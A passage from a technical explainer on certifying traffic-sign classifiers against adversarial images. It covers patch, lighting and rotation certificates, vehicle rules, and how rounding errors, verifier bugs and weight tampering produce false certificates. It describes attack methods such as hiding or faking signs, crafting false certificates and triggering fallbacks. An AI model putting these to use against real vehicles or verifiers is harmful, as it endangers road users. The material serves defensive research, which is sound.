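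One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory, often until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If an attack works in 84.8% of frames, the system processes 20 frames, and the results are independent, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.848^20, or about 4%. Real frames are not independent, because an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the true figure would be higher.

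The same memory can make it easier to create a false sign. An attack that produces a false sign in 10% of frames has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent frames, and the system may then remember that sign. Designers can require several consistent detections before the system accepts a sign, but this gives an attacker more chances to hide a real one.

Memory also affects which certificates would be useful. If a system remembers a sign after one detection, certifying that detection in a single frame during the approach would rule out a hiding attack, but ruling out a false sign would require a certificate that covers every frame.

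### Certificates for patches

A patch certificate covers any change to the pixels inside a small area, wherever that area is in the image. A verifier can produce one by checking each patch position separately, letting every pixel value under the patch range from 0 to 1 while keeping the rest of the image fixed. A 5×5 patch has 1,936 possible positions on a 48×48 sign image, so at 480 seconds per check, one image could take almost 11 days.

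*PatchCleanser*, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, avoids this by covering parts of the image. It uses a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the classifier gives the correct class for the original image under every single mask and every pair of masks (630 pairs for 36 masks), no patch of the chosen size can change the final answer.

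The proof depends on how the program chooses that answer.

1. The program classifies the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that class. At least one mask hides the patch, and the classifier is correct under that mask, so the agreed class is correct.
2. If the answers differ, the program takes each mask that led to a minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. It accepts the minority answer only if the class never changes.
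3. A wrong minority answer cannot pass this test, because one of the added masks hides the patch. The two masks then leave an image that the classifier is known to classify correctly.
4. If the correct class is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch reveals it. Adding any other mask leaves the class correct, so the program accepts it.
5. If no minority answer passes, the program returns the majority answer, which must be the correct one.

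On ImageNet, this method had an ordinary accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The certificate holds however much the pixels within the patch change, so it covers a sticker that turns white into black. However, a certificate for one patch does not cover several separate stickers like those on the stop sign, unless the masks allow for them.

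If changing one pixel switches the classifier's output from red to green, no sound method can certify the image against a patch that can cover that pixel. Wu and colleagues' attacks therefore rule out patch certificates for some of the Nexar images.

### Certificates for lighting and rotation

A uniform change in brightness can be large in L2 even if it looks harmless. Adding ten brightness steps to every value of a 48×48 colour image gives an L2 distance of 3.3. All such changes depend on one number, the amount of brightness added, so certifying robustness to them is much easier than certifying robustness to arbitrary changes in all 6,912 values.

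*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing to this idea. The program adds the same random amount to every pixel in a copy of the image, rather than separate noise to each, and takes a vote over many copies. The earlier proof still works, but the certified radius now limits the change in brightness. If the random amount has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 99% of the copies get the same class, the radius is 0.2 × 2.33 ≈ 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. A uniform change of this size has an L2 distance of 39, far beyond any ordinary certificate. The formula assumes that values can go above 1 or below 0. A real camera cuts them off, which loses detail that changing the brightness afterwards cannot restore.

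Rotation also depends on one number, but it moves edges across pixels. In a 48×48 image, a 1° rotation moves points near the border, 24 pixels from the centre, by 0.42 pixels. At a sharp edge between black and white, a pixel can therefore change by about 0.42 of its range. An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 would cover rotations of only about 0.075° at such an edge.

TSS handles rotation by sampling many angles and bounding how much the image can change between them. It certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images for all rotations up to 30° in either direction. A verifier can instead calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of angles and check the box of images these bounds define. This is simple but loose, because the box also contains many images that no rotation could produce.

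The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses such boxes for small movements of a camera in a room. In 2026 the best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 checks and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025°. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second.

Another approach is to train a second network to generate realistic images from a few numbers, and verify both networks together. One VNN-COMP benchmark generates images of a vehicle ahead of the camera from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the distance estimated from the image stays close to the distance used to generate it. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of the 21 cases and refuted it in 12. A proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it is useful for a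 real camera only if those images are realistic and varied enough.

### What vehicle rules require

The main rules and standards for road vehicles require evidence of safety but do not set a minimum certified radius. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera misreads a worn sign. It requires manufacturers to identify and test for such situations, and largely leaves the choice of methods to them.

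The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. These systems determine the speed limit from cameras, maps or both, and the approval tests include driving past signs on a test track and on public roads. The tests measure ordinary accuracy under realistic conditions, but they can't rule out rare adversarial examples, for the same reasons that random testing can't.

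The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. But most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The European Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it updates those rules.

A manufacturer that wanted to include certified radii in its safety case could use ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary 2023 standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The standard is not specific to vehicles. Aviation has gone further. Collins Aerospace, which supplied a VNN-COMP benchmark on aircraft maintenance, says that developers must use high-assurance design and verification methods to get safety-critical aircraft functions approved. In 2023 it published a report with the EU's aviation safety agency on how formal methods could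 help developers meet this requirement for machine learning.

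## What a certified radius does not guarantee

A certified radius at an input shows that a system is safe there only if the certificate is correct, the prediction is right, every image in the ball should have the same label, the ball contains the changes that matter, and radii measured on test images hold for new images too. Researchers have found problems with each of these assumptions, and remedies for some.

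### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but networks and verifiers mostly compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format). Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. A long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, and two programs that run the same network may compute slightly different scores.

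Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find misclassified images inside balls that the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had certified. They took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and darkened every image until the verifier could only just certify it. In the ball around each darkened image, they found the image where the correct class had the smallest lead and made tiny random changes to it, hoping that rounding would flip the class. They tried this with five programs for running each network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

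Looser verifiers are harder to refute in this way. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the limit. However, Jia and Rinard built a network with specially chosen weights for which CROWN's certificate was false.

Rounding can also affect the calculation of the radius itself. The formula for a linear classifier gives the exact maximum safe radius (MSR), so if the computer rounds the result up, the ball contains a misclassified point. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for misclassified points just inside the computed radius. They found them for more than half of the inputs on random linear classifiers and for up to 15% on an MNIST network certified with β-CROWN. The distances to these points were also computed in floating point. When Jin and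 colleagues required the true distance to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the error depends on the network and the input. In some cases, Jin and colleagues still found adversarial examples after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which computes a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up, for every number. The lower limit of the radius is then safe to report.

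### Errors in verification programs

Programming mistakes can cause larger errors than rounding. For the main benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Some of these answers are claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, not false proofs. The list may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually discover one only if another program finds a counterexample.

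In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a randomly chosen point near the edge of each ball and to resist attacks everywhere else in the ball. They kept only the cases in which strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, found no counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and any verifier that certifies a ball containing one of them has a bug.

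Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested certified unsafe balls. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified ten on networks with an average pooling layer, which replaces each block of numbers with its average. Both programs used the same software library, which mistakenly handled the blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues reported it. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 19 of 20 unsafe balls on small vision transformers, and the cause remains unknown.

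The shared bug shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they use the same code. A stronger safeguard is a proof from the verifier that a separate, simpler program can check. The VNN-COMP organisers hope to require such proofs.

### A certifier that accepted almost everything

Lipschitz certificates need much less code than a full verifier, but this code can also be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021.

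The most serious flaw affected networks with small weights. The certifier repeatedly divided a vector by its length, first adding a billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights were small, the length could be less than a billionth, and the certifier then underestimated the Lipschitz constant. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust within an L2 distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within this distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

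The second flaw was that the certifier accepted any radius when all scores were equal, although a tie means the input lies on a class boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third flaw was a rounding error that produced Lipschitz constants of zero for networks with extremely small weights.

The certifier also used the power method to estimate the spectral norm of a weight matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector. The method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, which turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current v, so it can be smaller than the spectral norm but never larger. If the Lipschitz constant is underestimated as a result, the certified radius is too large.

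Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After k replacements, the 2^k-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on the original spectral norm.

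For example, let M multiply the first of two numbers by 3 and leave the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. The power method starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Replacements | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

Stopping the power method at 2.236 would make the certified radius a third too large. If the method started from (0, 1), its estimate would stay at 1 and the radius would be three times as large as it should be.

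### A verified certifier and what it left out

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that a program meets its specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but this has to be done only once per network. Certifying an image then takes about 8 milliseconds.

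On normally trained networks, the verified certifier gave almost the same results as the flawed one. The share of images both correctly classified and certified differed by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. The flaws therefore matter mainly when someone has manipulated the network or the input, for instance if a company relies on a certifier to check a network downloaded from an untrusted source.

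The specification still assumed that the network computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that certificates relying on this assumption can be false when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. For the normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

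Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at an L2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, he found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. On a CIFAR-10 network with similar changes, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

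Murray calculates how much rounding could change the scores anywhere in the ball, and certifies an image only if its margin is large enough to allow for this as well. Certifying an image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. Running the networks with 64-bit numbers avoids this loss. The new method correctly certifies nothing for the tampered networks. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program he used in the experiments is unverified.

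Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, still assume real arithmetic. PyRAT is an exception, according to its developers' description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and outputs to multiples of fixed steps, so that the verifier and the network can compute exactly the same numbers.

### Predictions that are stable but wrong

Even a correct certificate guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, so a wrong prediction stays wrong throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true label while the network is in use, and no current method is close to providing that.

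The results of Tobler and colleagues allow us to calculate how often certified predictions are wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Images certified | Certified predictions that are wrong | Other predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 83.7 | 4.9 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.1 | 22 | 60 |

More than a fifth of the certified predictions on CIFAR-10 are wrong. A certificate is still some evidence that a prediction is right, because uncertified predictions in the table are wrong far more often on all three datasets. This is an observed correlation, and the proof does not ensure that it will hold for other data.

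Published comparisons mostly avoid the problem by using certified accuracy, which counts only correctly classified images. In use, nobody knows which images those are.

### Balls that contain other true classes

If a certified ball is large enough, it may contain images that really belong to another class. The certificate then guarantees that the classifier mislabels those images, because it gives them the original class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, in which the prediction changes but the true class does not.

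Tramèr and colleagues altered images within a network's certified radius and asked people to label the results. People assigned many of the altered images to a new class, while the network still predicted the old one. The researchers also found that training against ordinary adversarial examples can make a network more prone to this error.

L-infinity radii on MNIST cannot be very large. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every image is within 0.5 of a uniform grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. If a 3 and a 7 both had certified radii of 0.5, the classifier would have to assign the grey image to both classes. Even within a radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade a digit's white strokes to 0.6 and draw parts of another digit with pixel values of 0.4.

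The L2 distance between images of two different traffic signs depends on the contrast. Suppose 20 pixels must change to turn the 3 of a "30" sign into an 8. In bright light, with black digits on white, each pixel's three colour values change by 1, which gives a distance of 7.7. At dusk, the digits and the background may differ by only 0.1, which reduces the distance to 0.77. A certified radius of 1 for the dark "30" would then guarantee that the network reads "30" on an image that really shows "80".

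This objection matters little at the radii usually used for colour photographs. An L-infinity change of at most 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees, and most certified L2 radii on CIFAR-10 are below 1. It matters more for simple images such as digits, for dark or faint pictures, and for anyone who assumes that a larger radius is always better. The ideal radius at an image is the distance to the nearest image with a different true class. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly, but a developer can set a limit based on each image's contrast and treat any larger radius as a warning.

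### Harmless changes outside the ball

L2 distance does not match people's idea of a small change. In a 48×48 image of a "120" sign with black digits on white, the "1" might be a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 15 pixels tall. If the camera turns very slightly and the sign moves one pixel to the right, the left column of the stroke becomes white and a new column on the right becomes black. The 30 pixels in these columns have 90 colour values, and each changes by 1. That alone gives an L2 distance of √90 ≈ 9.5, and the other digits and the rim of the sign add to it.

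Yet Wu and colleagues' altered "go right or straight" sign was misclassified after a change of 0.88, less than a tenth as large. A certificate with a radius of 1 would rule out misclassification from changes this small, but it would not cover the one-pixel shift.

A larger radius would not solve this. Erasing the "1" also changes 30 pixels from black to white, so the resulting "20" sign is at the same distance of 9.5 from the original. Every L2 ball around the original that contains the shifted "120" therefore also contains this "20".

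Defenders of norm balls can argue that robustness within one is a minimum requirement. A classifier that fails after an invisible change is unreliable even if it withstands other kinds of change, and an attacker who can alter the image file can make such invisible changes. Separate certificates exist for patches, lighting and rotation.

A program can also combine small balls with other checks, such as testing every shift of an image. Shifts of up to three whole pixels horizontally and vertically produce only 49 images, including the original. If the program certifies an L2 ball of the same small radius around each one, and all 49 have the same class, the network withstands any of these shifts followed by any change within that radius. With a Lipschitz network, this takes 49 runs. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel also require a bound on how the image changes between whole-pixel positions.

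### From test images to new ones

A certificate applies to one input and its surroundings, but a car's classifier will receive images that were not in any test set. Test results can support a statistical statement about new images if the test images were drawn independently from the same source. For example, 95.40% of Tobler and colleagues' 10,000 MNIST test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.3. If those conditions hold, the 95% confidence interval for the share among new digits is about 95.0% to 95.8%.

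A user cannot predict the next image's certified radius from the average radius, however precisely the average is measured. Suppose the average is 0.5 and no radius can exceed 1.91, the limit for randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Then 26% of the images could have a radius of 1.91 and the other 74% could have none.

Test images are often not independent. GTSRB has 30 pictures of each sign, taken as the car approached it, so its 12,630 test images show only 421 signs. For a network with a certified accuracy of 60%, the margin of error would be 0.9 percentage points if the images were independent, but 4.7 points if all the pictures of a sign gave the same result.

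New images may also come from different conditions. Wang and colleagues call this dataset shift and list blur, rain, snow and signal distortion among the typical causes of degraded images. The sign classifiers with one-bit weights, trained on German signs, were 7 to 15 percentage points less accurate on Belgian and Chinese ones. Statistics from the German test images would not have predicted this drop, and they do not protect against an attacker who chooses which images the system receives.

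### Certifying each image in use

A system can avoid relying on test images by computing a certificate for every image it receives. This is straightforward with a global Lipschitz constant, which holds for all possible inputs, including pictures taken in snow or fog. The system only has to compute the margin for each new image. The test results are then mainly useful for predicting how often the system will fail to certify an image.

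Such a certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the image. Suppose the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker could change the original by at most 0.5. The original is then inside the certified ball, so the attack cannot have changed the predicted class.

Whether a certified radius rules out a successful attack depends on how much the attacker can change the input. Suppose a classifier assigns positive numbers to class A and negative numbers to class B, and the original input is 1. An attacker who can change the input by 3 can turn it into −2. The classifier then wrongly predicts class B with a certified radius of 2, which is larger than the original input's radius of 1.

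The time needed to certify an input depends on the method. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, which is enough for Murray's certifier on small networks. Randomized smoothing takes many seconds per image, and Brau and colleagues rule out complete verification for real-time use on networks of practical size.

The system also needs a fallback for images it cannot certify, such as using map data or handing control to the driver. Tobler and colleagues' certifier would send about 4% of MNIST images to this fallback, but 54% of CIFAR-10 images, which is too many for most purposes.

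Attackers may also try to trigger the fallback. If the certified radius is computed from a global Lipschitz constant, a change of size r can reduce it by at most r, so an image whose original radius is at least 2r keeps a radius of at least r after the change. For images with smaller radii, an attacker may be able to prevent certification without changing the class, so the fallback has to be safe too.
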